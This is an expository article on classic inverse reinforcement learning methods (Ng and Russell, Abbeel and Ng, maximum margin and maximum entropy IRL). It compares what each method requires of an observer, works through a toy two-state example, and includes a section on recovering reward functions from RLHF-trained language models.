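# What classic inverse reinforcement learning requires of an observer: the agent's policy, repeated planning and full trajectories

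## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer tries to work out which reward an agent is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, which is a numerical score for each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

Knowing what an agent wants helps to predict what it will do. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) give the example of a car merging into a crowded freeway, which has to anticipate the car already in the lane. They also list work on forecasting the routes of taxis and perimeter patrols and the movements of pedestrians. Another use is imitation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but did not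 believe they could write down a reward for "driving well", because a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane and much else without stating the weights. A third use is assistance. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) start from the premise that a helpful autonomous system needs to align its values with those of the people around it.

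The classic methods of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are Ng and Russell's (2000), maximum entropy IRL (2008), relative entropy IRL (2011) and structured classification-based IRL (2012). All of them infer a reward, but they differ considerably in what the observer must have to use them. An observer who can only watch the agent may have little of what they require.

### The agent's world

All four methods describe the observed agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities, usually called the dynamics, give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward here depends on the state alone, as in Abbeel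 and Ng's paper; they note that letting it depend on the action too causes no extra difficulty.

One small example illustrates all the methods. There are two places, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch. Stay always keeps the agent where it is, and switch always takes it to the other place. The agent collects a reward of θ_A for each time step it spends in A and θ_B for each time step it spends in B. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts in A, goes to B and stays there for as long as the observer watches.

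A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or its action probabilities, in every state. The observed agent's policy is "switch in A, stay in B". The original papers call this agent the expert, though it may be less competent than the word implies. A trajectory is an ordered run of states and actions, here A, switch, B, stay, B, stay and so on. A transition is one step of a trajectory, such as (A, switch, B). In this world one short trajectory reveals the whole policy, since the agent passes through both states. In a world with thousands of states, a trajectory includes only some of them, and the policy in the rest stays unknown.

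### Value and feature expectations

The value of a policy π from a state s is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], where s₀ = s.

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first and follows π from then on:

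Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Suppose θ_A = 0 and θ_B = 1. Under the observed policy, B has a value of 10 and A has a value of 9, because the agent in A needs one step to reach B. Staying in A for one extra step before moving has an action value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 0.9 less than moving immediately.

Most of the classic work also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features of state s and θ is the list of unknown weights. A feature is a number that describes some aspect of a state. In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, one feature indicates whether the car has just hit another, and others indicate its lane. In the two-place world, the features indicate the place, so φ(A) = (1, 0), φ(B) = (0, 1) and θ = (θ_A, θ_B).

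Linearity helps because the weights do not vary with time or chance, so they come out of the sum and the expectation:

V^π = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ) ] = θ · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = θ · μ(π).

The vector μ(π), called the policy's feature expectation, gives the expected discounted total of each feature the agent meets. For the observed agent starting in A, it is (1, 9), because the agent visits A once at full weight and then B at weights 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The value is therefore θ_A + 9θ_B for any weights θ_A and θ_B.

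So a policy's value depends on the policy only through μ, and two policies with the same μ earn the same return under every reward of this form. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base their account of imitation on this fact. A policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations also matches the demonstrator's return under the true reward, even though nobody knows that reward. Abbeel and Ng give an approximate version, in which two policies whose feature expectations are within ε of each other have values that differ by at most ε, for any weight vector of length 1 or less.

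An observer can estimate μ by adding up the discounted features along each trajectory and averaging over trajectories. Abbeel and Ng prove that a certain number of trajectories is enough even in the worst case. That number grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred. But in their driving simulator, one two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles was enough for the algorithm to reproduce that style, at least as judged by eye.

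### Evaluating a policy and finding the best one

Computing the value of a fixed policy is called policy evaluation. Each state has one linear equation, which says that its value equals its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the observed agent, the equations are V(A) = θ_A + 0.9 V(B) and V(B) = θ_B + 0.9 V(B). With N states there are N equations in N unknowns, and solving them directly takes on the order of N³ arithmetic steps.

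Finding the best policy for a given reward is the forward problem, also called planning or solving the MDP. The equation for each state now contains a maximum over actions, so the system is no longer linear. Trying every policy is impractical except in toy cases. With M actions and N states there are M^N deterministic policies, so the two-place world has four, but a world with two actions and twenty states has more than a million.

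Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describe the standard ways around this in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft. Policy iteration evaluates the current policy, switches each state to the action that now looks best, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round takes about N³ + N²M steps. Value iteration skips the exact evaluation and repeatedly applies the equation with the maximum to every state, which takes about N²M steps per sweep. The number of sweeps depends heavily on the discount factor, γ. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound guarantees a policy within 0.01 of the best value after about 100 sweeps when γ = 0.9, and after about 1,450 when γ = 0.99.

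That computation is manageable for a single reward in a small world. An observer can also evaluate a policy by sweeps, at about N² steps each, so solving the forward problem once need not take much more computation than evaluating a policy once. The feature expectation of a fixed policy does not depend on θ, so the observer can evaluate it once and use the result for every candidate reward. But the best policy does depend on θ, so a method that compares the observed behaviour with the best behaviour under each candidate has to solve the forward problem again whenever the candidate changes. This repeated solving is the inner loop, and it is what makes IRL computationally difficult.

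Both calculations, as described, also assume the dynamics are known. Model-free methods use sampled experience instead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes Monte Carlo methods, which use the total reward once an episode ends, from temporal-difference methods, which update their estimates after each step and so can learn from incomplete sequences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the samples come from an agent acting in its environment, which an observer may not be able to do.

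### The inverse problem and its ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an MDP with the reward removed. Given the agent's policy or a set of its trajectories, the learner tries to find the reward that best explains the agent's behaviour. In the simplest version, this is a reward under which the observed policy is optimal. In the classical set-up, as Arora and Doshi describe it, the learner sees every state and action and knows all the transition probabilities.

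Stated like that, the problem has a useless answer, which is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns zero, so the observed one is optimal. Many other rewards also make the observed policy optimal. In the two-place world, the agent's behaviour is optimal for (θ_A, θ_B) = (0, 1), (0, 50), (5, 6) and (−3, −2). This is reward ambiguity, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call degeneracy. Watching the agent for longer does not remove it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell with noticing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

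Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which policy is best. But as Gleave and Toyer point out, other differences do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. If the agent could also have gone to a third place, C, but never did, its behaviour fits both a reward that puts C above A and one that puts C below A. If somebody then closes B, the two rewards lead to opposite predictions about where the agent will go. An IRL method therefore needs some rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, and its results depend on that rule as well as on the data.

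### Copying the actions instead

If the goal is only to make a machine behave like the observed agent, inferring a reward may be unnecessary. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to fit a function from states to the agent's actions. It needs only recorded state–action pairs, and requires no planning or model of the dynamics.

The usual objection to cloning a policy is that mistakes compound. A small error takes the copy into a state the original agent seldom visited, where it has fewer examples to draw on and errs again. Gammelli and colleagues treat this mismatch between training and deployment, called covariate shift, as one of the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. Older analysis found that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy could grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) weaken the objection in *Is Behavior Cloning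 All You Need?* by proving that the number need grow only in proportion to the length if the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to the action the agent took. Their proof covers deterministic policies that apply the same rule at every step, and it assumes that the learner's class of policies contains the right one.

A better reason for wanting the reward is that it remains useful when the environment changes. Suppose the two-place world is rewired so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" leaves it where it is. A copy of the old policy presses "switch" in A and never leaves. If it starts in B, it presses "stay" and moves to A. An agent that has the reward, with θ_B above θ_A, and knows about the rewiring can plan again and go to B. Arora and Doshi note more generally that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable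 while the reward still applies.

Abbeel and Ng also found that IRL needed less data than a simple form of imitation. They tested both on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks of which a few carried reward, with moves that failed 30% of the time. Their IRL algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few trajectories. The baseline, which repeated the demonstrator's action in states that appeared in the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more. This baseline was crude, though, and the comparison favored the IRL algorithm, which had features that matched the blocks, did not have to learn the dynamics from the demonstrations, and called an exact MDP solver at every iteration.

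### What the observer has to supply

In that experiment, the algorithm needed less data because it had more knowledge and did more computation. Data, knowledge and computation are worth considering separately because an observer may have plenty of one and none of another.

| Kind | What a method may require | In the two-place world |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole policy | "Switch in A, stay in B" |
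| Data | Full trajectories | A, switch, B, stay, B, … from the start |
| Data | Single transitions | (B, stay, B) and (A, switch, B), in any order |
| Data | Trajectories from other policies | Runs in which something lingers in A or leaves B |
| Knowledge | Dynamics | Stay keeps the place, switch changes it |
| Knowledge | Features | Reward depends on the place and nothing else |
| Computation | One policy evaluation | Two linear equations, solved once |
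| Computation | One solve | The best policy for one pair (θ_A, θ_B) |
| Computation | Many solves | A new best policy for every pair tried |

The agent's whole policy is the hardest kind of data to obtain, because it includes what the agent would do in states it never enters. Full trajectories are easier to obtain, but the observer has to follow the agent from the start without a gap. An observer can collect single transitions from scattered observations. Trajectories from other policies need not involve the observed agent, but they require a record of someone acting differently in the same environment.

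An observer who does not know the dynamics can estimate them by counting where each action led, but only for the actions the agent took. The agent that goes straight to B never stays in A, so even more recordings of it would not show what staying in A does. The observer needs this information because the observed policy is optimal only in comparison with alternatives such as staying in A. The missing transition has to come from prior knowledge, another agent's record, or an assumption that staying works in A as it does in B.

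## Ng and Russell's method, which starts from the whole policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell compare the agent's action in each state with every other action it could have taken there, and write each comparison as an inequality. Writing all the inequalities requires the agent's policy in every state and the dynamics of every action. Not all three of the paper's algorithms need this much. One works on a finite table of states, one uses features to describe very large worlds, and one uses trajectories in place of the full policy.

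### The condition for optimality

To simplify the algebra, Ng and Russell relabel the actions so that a1 is whatever the agent does in each state. In the two-place world, a1 means "switch" in A and "stay" in B, so it always leads to B. The other action, a2, always leads to A. P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, with one row for each starting state. Both rows of P_a1 are (0, 1), and both rows of P_a2 are (1, 0).

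The linear equations for the value of the observed policy are called the Bellman equations. In matrix form they are

V = R + γP_a1 V, which gives V = (I − γP_a1)^−1 R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1, and each of its rows gives the expected discounted visits to every state from one starting state. In the example the row for A is the feature expectation (1, 9) and the row for B is (0, 10), so V(A) = R_A + 9R_B and V(B) = 10R_B.

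A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. In every state, taking some other action once and then returning to the policy must not earn more than following the policy throughout. Policy iteration uses the same test to decide when to stop. A departure changes only where the agent lands next, since the reward for the present state is the same either way. The condition is therefore P_a1 V ≥ P_a V for every other action a, and substituting for V gives

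(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^−1 R ≥ 0,

with the inequality holding in every row. The reward is the only unknown, and it enters linearly. A world with N states and M actions has N(M − 1) of these inequalities. In the two-place world there are two, and both reduce to V(B) − V(A) = R_B − R_A ≥ 0. The observed policy is optimal for every reward that puts B at least as high as A, and for no others.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

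The condition still admits a reward of zero, and any other reward that is the same everywhere. Ng and Russell narrow the field with two rules of thumb: a good reward makes departures from the policy as costly as possible, and it is small and simple. Fischer, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the optimisation problem that results, which is to maximise

Σ_s min_{a ≠ a1} [ (P_a1(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP_a1)^−1 R ] − λ‖R‖₁

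subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. Here P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. The sum adds up the gap between the agent's action and the next-best one over all states. The L1 norm ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and penalising it tends to push many rewards to exactly zero. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bound R_max has to be there because doubling a reward doubles every gap, so without a bound the total could grow for ever. The whole problem is a linear program, a type that standard software solves reliably.

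In the two-place world, the gap is R_B − R_A in both states. With rewards bounded by 1, the program maximises 2(R_B − R_A) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B|). Raising R_B from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.2 to the sum of the gaps and 0.1λ to the penalty, and lowering R_A from 0 to −0.1 has the same effect. If λ is below 2, both changes increase the objective until the rewards reach their bounds, so the program returns (R_A, R_B) = (−1, 1). If λ is above 2, both changes decrease the objective, so it returns (0, 0).

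The output is (−1, 1) whether the agent's true rewards are (0, 1), (0, 50) or (5, 6), because the true rewards affect the input only through the policy. The −1 for A comes from the rules of thumb and the bound, and doesn't measure how much the agent dislikes A. An observer who restricted rewards to between 0 and 1 would get (0, 1) instead.

In general, there is a threshold for λ above which the program returns only zeros. Fischer recommends a value just below it, which gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker derive a formula for the threshold in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), and in practice they find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

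Adding the third place, C, shows why λ matters. Suppose the agent can move from any place to any other in one step, and always goes to B. The gap in each state is now R_B minus the larger of R_A and R_C. For λ below 1.5, the program returns 1 for B and −1 for the other two. Between 1.5 and 3, it returns 1 for B and 0 for the others, which is the simpler reward that the advice about λ aims for. Above 3, it returns 0 for all three. The result doesn't distinguish A from C at any of these settings, even though the observer has the whole policy.

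### What the program costs and where it fails

The method needs little computation. It takes one matrix inversion, which amounts to evaluating the observed policy, and one linear program, and it does not require solving the forward problem. Zhu and colleagues ran the program on a 16 by 16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move, and it took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. They say other IRL methods take minutes for worlds of similar size. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the true policy in 94% of states. They also stress that the problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. Most other IRL formulations are not convex. Zhu and colleagues consider convexity valuable in neuroscience, where later analyses and experiments may depend on the inferred reward.

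The program assumes that the agent's behaviour is optimal everywhere for one fixed reward. Suppose the agent in the two-place world switches places at every step. Its choice in A requires V(B) ≥ V(A), and its choice in B requires V(A) ≥ V(B). Only equal rewards satisfy both, so for any λ above zero the program returns zero reward for both places. A person who goes to work in the morning and home in the evening would produce the same result if the state recorded only the place, not the time of day.

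Zhu and colleagues deal with such cases by cutting the record into stretches, each with its own goal. They tested this on a "greedy snake" that chased a reward around a 48 by 48 grid. The reward jumped to a random cell whenever the snake reached it, and the record held 2,022 actions and 48 jumps. For each stretch, they applied the optimality condition only to the states the snake had visited, so they did not need its policy anywhere else. The program located every reward, the inferred rewards predicted 94% of the actions, and the total computing time was under half a second. But the researchers supplied the times of the jumps, and each stretch ended when the snake reached its reward, so the location was not hard to guess. Restricting the condition to visited states also has a drawback, because the program no longer compares the agent's path with alternatives that lead off it.

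The method is also sensitive to errors in its other input, the dynamics, when the observer has to estimate them. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generated 30 random worlds with five states and five actions, and estimated the dynamics of each from samples. They checked whether the recovered reward made the observed policy optimal under the true dynamics. Ng and Russell's program often failed this check, even with many samples. Komanduru and Honorio's version, which requires a minimum gap in every state, passed in almost every trial once it had enough samples. A likely reason is that the original program maximises the sum of the gaps and may leave some of them at zero, where a slight error in the dynamics can make another action better than the observed one.

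Komanduru and Honorio's guarantee requires on the order of n² log(nk)/β² samples, where n is the number of states and k the number of actions. β is the smallest gap between the agent's actions and the alternatives under the reward that separates them best, scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1. For the worlds they tested, β was about 0.003, and the formula gives nearly eight million samples before any constants. If no reward strictly separates the agent's actions from the alternatives, as with the agent that goes back and forth, no finite number of samples is enough. They also drew their samples by taking random actions in every state, which someone who only watches the agent cannot do.

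### Worlds too large for a table

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the observer cannot list a reward for each state or write down every inequality. Ng and Russell here use a reward that is linear in known features. The observed policy's value is then V = θ₁V₁ + … + θ_dV_d, where V_i is the value the policy would have if feature i alone were the reward. The observer has to approximate each V_i only once.

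The expected value of the next state must still be at least as high under a1 as under any other action. The algorithm checks this condition on a large but finite sample of states. The features may now be too crude to express any reward, other than zero, that satisfies the condition everywhere, so Ng and Russell allow violations but penalise them. If x is the expected value under the agent's action minus the expected value under an alternative, the program adds up p(x), where p(x) = x if x is positive or zero and p(x) = 2x if it is negative. A shortfall of 1 in one state thus cancels an advantage of 2 in another. The factor of 2 is a heuristic choice. The weights must stay between −1 and 1.

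The observer still needs the policy when it samples states, because to approximate V_i from a sampled state, it has to know what the agent would do there and in all the states that could follow.

### Trajectories in place of the policy

Ng and Russell regard the remaining case as the more realistic one, in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. The algorithm for it gives up comparing actions state by state and compares whole policies from the starting state s₀. It has five steps:

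1. Estimate the agent's feature expectation from its trajectories. Weighting it by θ gives an estimate of the agent's value, V̂*(s₀).
2. Do the same for each policy π_i in a comparison set, using simulated trajectories. The set starts with one policy chosen at random.
3. Solve a linear program for the weights that maximise Σ p(V̂*(s₀) − V̂_i(s₀)), the penalised sum of the agent's advantages over the policies in the set, with every weight between −1 and 1.
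4. Find the best policy for the resulting reward and add it to the set.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the reward is satisfactory.

In the two-place world, suppose the random policy is "stay everywhere". Starting from A, it collects discounted totals of (10, 0), while the observed agent collects (1, 9). The agent's advantage is −9θ_A + 9θ_B, which is largest when the weights (θ_A, θ_B) are (−1, 1). The best policy for that reward goes to B and stays there, so its totals are also (1, 9). Adding it to the set doesn't change the weights, so the observer can stop after solving the forward problem once.

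Ng and Russell's method can work from trajectories instead of the whole policy, but the observer then has to plan repeatedly. The whole policy gives the agent's choice in every state, so the observer can establish that it is optimal by making a local comparison in each state, without planning. Trajectories show only how well the agent does from the start. To find out whether it could have done better under a candidate reward, the observer has to work out the best policy for that reward. This planning problem recurs in every round, and larger worlds need many rounds. Abbeel and Ng's later algorithm has the same loop but aims to match the agent's feature expectations.

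The calculation also no longer uses the agent's actions, since the features depend only on the states it visits. But the observer needs full trajectories. A gap in the middle removes part of the discounted total, and a missing beginning makes the discounting wrong for everything after it. The observer must also be able to simulate other policies, which takes either a model of the dynamics or a working copy of the environment.

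Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of lecture slides, calls the algorithm "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step.

### The original experiments

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on problems where they already knew the true reward. They gave the table-based program the optimal policy and exact dynamics for a 5 by 5 grid, where the agent starts in the lower left corner and earns a reward of 1 in the upper right. Each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. A figure from the paper, reproduced in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, shows that the recovered reward becomes simpler as λ rises.

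Ng and Russell tested the feature-based algorithm on the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives. The state consists of position and velocity, but the candidate rewards combined 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions of position alone. In a second version, the goal was at the bottom of the valley, where the reward was 1; it was 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor was 0.99. Shaz-5 repeated the hill-top version in a public code repository, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, and obtained a reward with the same structure as the true one.

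For the trajectory algorithm, a continuous square with sides of length 1 replaced the grid. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in some direction, plus noise, and the reward was 1 in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. The features were a 15 by 15 array of bell-shaped functions. The algorithm used 5,000 simulated trajectories of 30 steps for each policy, according to lecture slides on the paper (Sambuz's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning; Apprenticeship learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The best policy under the recovered reward differed from the best policy under the true reward in 3% to 10% of cases. It still earned about as much true reward, so the two policies must have differed mostly where the choice of action made little difference.

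These results show that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold. The agent was optimal, the experimenters knew the environment's dynamics, and in the continuous grid they could generate 150,000 steps of behaviour per policy. Someone observing a person would probably see no more than a few dozen runs from the same starting point.

### When an observer has the whole policy

No observer has the whole policy of a person or an animal. A driver's policy includes what the driver would do if a lorry shed its load in the next lane, and recordings of ordinary traffic do not show that. An observer can ask people what they would do, but their answers are predictions and may be wrong.

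Software is different if the observer can run it. A chess program will produce a move for any legal position, including positions it would never reach in its own games. An observer could get the complete policy of a controller for the 16 by 16 grid in 256 queries, or somewhat more if the controller chooses at random and the observer has to estimate probabilities. The need for a complete policy, which rules out using the table-based program on people, is then easy to meet if the list of states is short.

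The program's objective counts every state equally, so an action in a state the software never normally enters affects the inferred reward as much as an action in a familiar one. A trained system may behave almost arbitrarily in such unfamiliar states, and the program will still infer the reward partly from that behaviour. Even the whole policy does not remove reward ambiguity, as the example with place C showed, but more varied data can help. Cao and colleagues prove that, for agents that favour better actions without always taking the best one, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve ambiguity that remains with a single environment. An observer who controls the software's surroundings can arrange such demonstrations. But the agent has to plan afresh in each environment, and a network with fixed weights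 may instead carry over what it learned in training.

### Inferring the rewards of language models

Language models are the most prominent software of this kind. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the dynamics simply add the chosen token to the end of the text. Anyone with the model's weights can compute its next-token probabilities after any text. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens, which is far too many states for the table-based program.

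Interest in applying inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to language models comes from how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on human judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is itself a neural network whose workings are hard to interpret. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) calls this opacity a safety problem and recommends IRL as one way to examine what such systems have learned.

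Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried it on two small open models, Pythia with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both by RLHF to write less toxic text, using a reward they had chosen, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' output. Their candidate reward was a weighted sum of the model's internal activations before RLHF. They looked for weights that gave non-toxic text from the trained model a higher score than toxic text from the earlier one. The basic loss function counts a pair in the wrong order twice as heavily as a pair in the right order, as in Ng and Russell's p(x).

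Joselowitz and colleagues needed a moderate level of access. They used text from the trained model, and text and activations from the model before RLHF, but no token probabilities. Someone who can only chat with a commercial model can get the trained model's text, but usually not the earlier model's text or activations. The method as Joselowitz and colleagues write it out generates new text for each candidate reward in a loop, but the training they describe is simpler and adjusts the weights on batches of 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a fixed pool. In a toy version with sentences such as "The {entity} is {adjective}", they found that precision fell from about 0.74 to 0.64 without toxic examples for contrast. Guessing would give about 0.5.

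In good training runs, the recovered rewards classified 84% of the test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the original reward in both cases. That improvement is not entirely reassuring, because it means the recovered rewards differ from the original. In the toy version, the rank correlation between recovered and true rewards was only 0.40. The method produced a good toxicity classifier, but the researchers already knew to look for toxicity.

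They also used the recovered rewards to train fresh copies of the models. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of producing toxic text was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after RLHF with the original reward and 6.2% after RLHF with the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%, so even the original reward had made little difference. When the RLHF run that supplied the demonstrations had gone badly, the recovered reward for the smaller model did no better than chance, and training on it raised the probability of toxic text to 16.5%.

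Reward ambiguity appeared here as well. Among 60 reward functions saved during training of the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues show eight that classified text about equally well but scored it quite differently. Some penalized toxic sentences heavily, while others heavily rewarded harmless ones, much as (−1, 0) and (0, 1) both send the agent to B. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this ambiguity a strength because it gives users several readings to choose from, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know which reward the model was trained on.

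*Beyond Imitation* (2025) makes fuller use of the policy. It concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts token by token, and proves that under standard assumptions this training is equivalent to a form of IRL. The reward can then be read from the trained model's probabilities:

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Over a whole text, the V terms cancel except at the two ends, so the log-probability of the text equals its total reward plus the difference in V between its end and its beginning. The calculation involves no planning, but it requires the probability of every token, and therefore either the model's weights or an interface that returns those probabilities. The function V is also unknown. Setting it to zero makes the reward equal to the log-probability, which only restates the policy, so the paper has to choose a baseline to get something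 more useful. The formula holds only if the agent picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, whereas Ng and Russell assume a perfectly optimal agent.

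## Maximum entropy IRL, which solves the MDP for every candidate reward

Ng and Russell's condition assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. People do make mistakes, and they also respond to things that the observer's features leave out, so zero may be the only reward that fits a record of their behaviour. Maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL) assumes that the agent takes better paths more often than worse ones but doesn't always take the best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. An observer who uses it doesn't need the agent's policy, but must know the dynamics and plan again whenever the candidate reward changes.

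### What feature matching leaves open

Maximum entropy IRL builds on feature expectation matching. Abbeel and Ng search for a policy whose feature expectations match the agent's, using much the same loop as Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm. Each round finds the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the agent beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to those already found. The loop stops when the margin is ε or less. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows no faster than k/((1 − γ)²ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor, where k is the number of features.

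A shorter version of the two-place example shows what the loop produces. The agent starts in A and makes two moves. There is no discounting, and θ_A is 0, so only visits to B matter. This agent is less consistent than the one in the earlier examples and visits B 1.6 times on average. Suppose the loop starts with the policy "stay in A", which never visits B. The agent does better than that policy if B has a positive weight, and the best policy for such a weight is "go to B and stay", which makes two visits. Neither policy matches the agent's average, so Abbeel and Ng mix them by choosing one at random before each run, here with an 80% chance of "go to B and stay" and a 20% chance of "stay in A".

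Other behaviour matches just as well. An agent that always moves to B first, then returns to A in 40% of its runs, also averages 1.6 visits. Ziebart and colleagues point out that Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing among the matches. Abbeel and Ng also warn that their algorithm may not recover the true reward. The mixture also rules out paths the agent may actually take, since neither of its two policies ever produces A, B, A.

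*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) looks for a single reward instead of a mixture. Each demonstrated path should earn more than any other path, by a margin that is larger for paths that differ more from the demonstration. The objective penalises shortfalls and large weights. Suppose the agent in the example either goes to B and stays or never leaves A, and the margin is the number of moves that leave the two paths in different places. With a light penalty on the weights, θ_B is 1 whether the agent goes to B in 60%, 80% or 100% of its runs. The best policy for that reward always visits B twice.

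Ziebart and colleagues object that maximum margin planning has trouble when no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which they say happens often. Maximum margin planning also requires repeated planning, because each correction to the weights requires the best path for every demonstration under the current reward, with the margins added in. Ratliff and colleagues could find these paths with A*, a fast search algorithm, though, when they taught a planner for outdoor robots to stay on roads or to keep off them.

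### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues choose among the matching behaviours by the principle of maximum entropy. They assign a probability to every whole path and, of all the distributions with the observed average feature counts, take the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Any other choice would favour some paths over others without support from the feature counts. In the example, the 80:20 mixture has an entropy of 0.50, and the behaviour that sometimes returns from B has 0.67. The highest possible entropy with 1.6 visits is 1.00.

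The form of the best distribution follows from a short calculation. Let f be the total of each feature along a path, and f̃ the average of these totals over the observed paths. The problem is to maximise −Σ P log P subject to Σ P f = f̃ and Σ P = 1. Attach a multiplier θ to the first constraint, with one component for each feature, and a multiplier η to the second. Setting the derivative for each path to zero gives

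−log P − 1 + θ·f + η = 0, and so P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ).

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible paths and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers act as reward weights, since θ·f is the total reward of a path. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

The weights that satisfy the constraint are also the ones that make the observed paths most probable. The average log-probability of those paths is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

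f̃ − Σ P(path) f(path),

which is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If the agent visits motorways more than the model predicts, their weight goes up. For deterministic dynamics the problem is convex, so repeated small steps along the gradient lead to the best weights from any starting point.

There are four possible paths in the two-move example. Writing x for exp(θ_B), they are:

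| Path | Visits to B | exp(θ·f) | Probability if x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| A, A, B | 1 | x | 0.16 |
| A, B, A | 1 | x | 0.16 |
| A, B, B | 2 | x² | 0.64 |

The expected number of visits to B is 2x/(1 + x). It equals 1.6 when x = 4, so θ_B = ln 4, or about 1.39. An observer without this formula could start from θ_B = 0, where the expected count is 1 and the gradient is 0.6. Adding the gradient gives θ_B = 0.6, where the expected count is 1.29 and the gradient is 0.31. After twelve such steps, θ_B is within 0.01 of ln 4.

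Zero reward no longer fits, because it would make all four paths equally likely and give one visit to B on average. Some ambiguity remains, since adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change the path probabilities when all paths have the same length, so the example can set θ_A to 0. But the scale of the reward now matters, unlike in Ng and Russell's program, because doubling θ_B would raise the expected number of visits to B from 1.6 to 1.88. θ_B combines how much the agent cares about B with how reliably it acts on that preference, and the data can't separate the two.

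If the agent always visits B twice, as the consistent agent in the earlier examples would, no finite weight fits. The expected count, 2x/(1 + x), is below 2 for every x, so the gradient stays positive and θ_B grows without limit. An observer can prevent this by penalising large weights. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of weight, θ_B settles at ln 19, about 2.9, and with a penalty of 0.01 it settles at about 5.3. The observer's choice of penalty then determines the size of the reward, as the choice of bound does in Ng and Russell's program. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimiser with a similar restraining effect.

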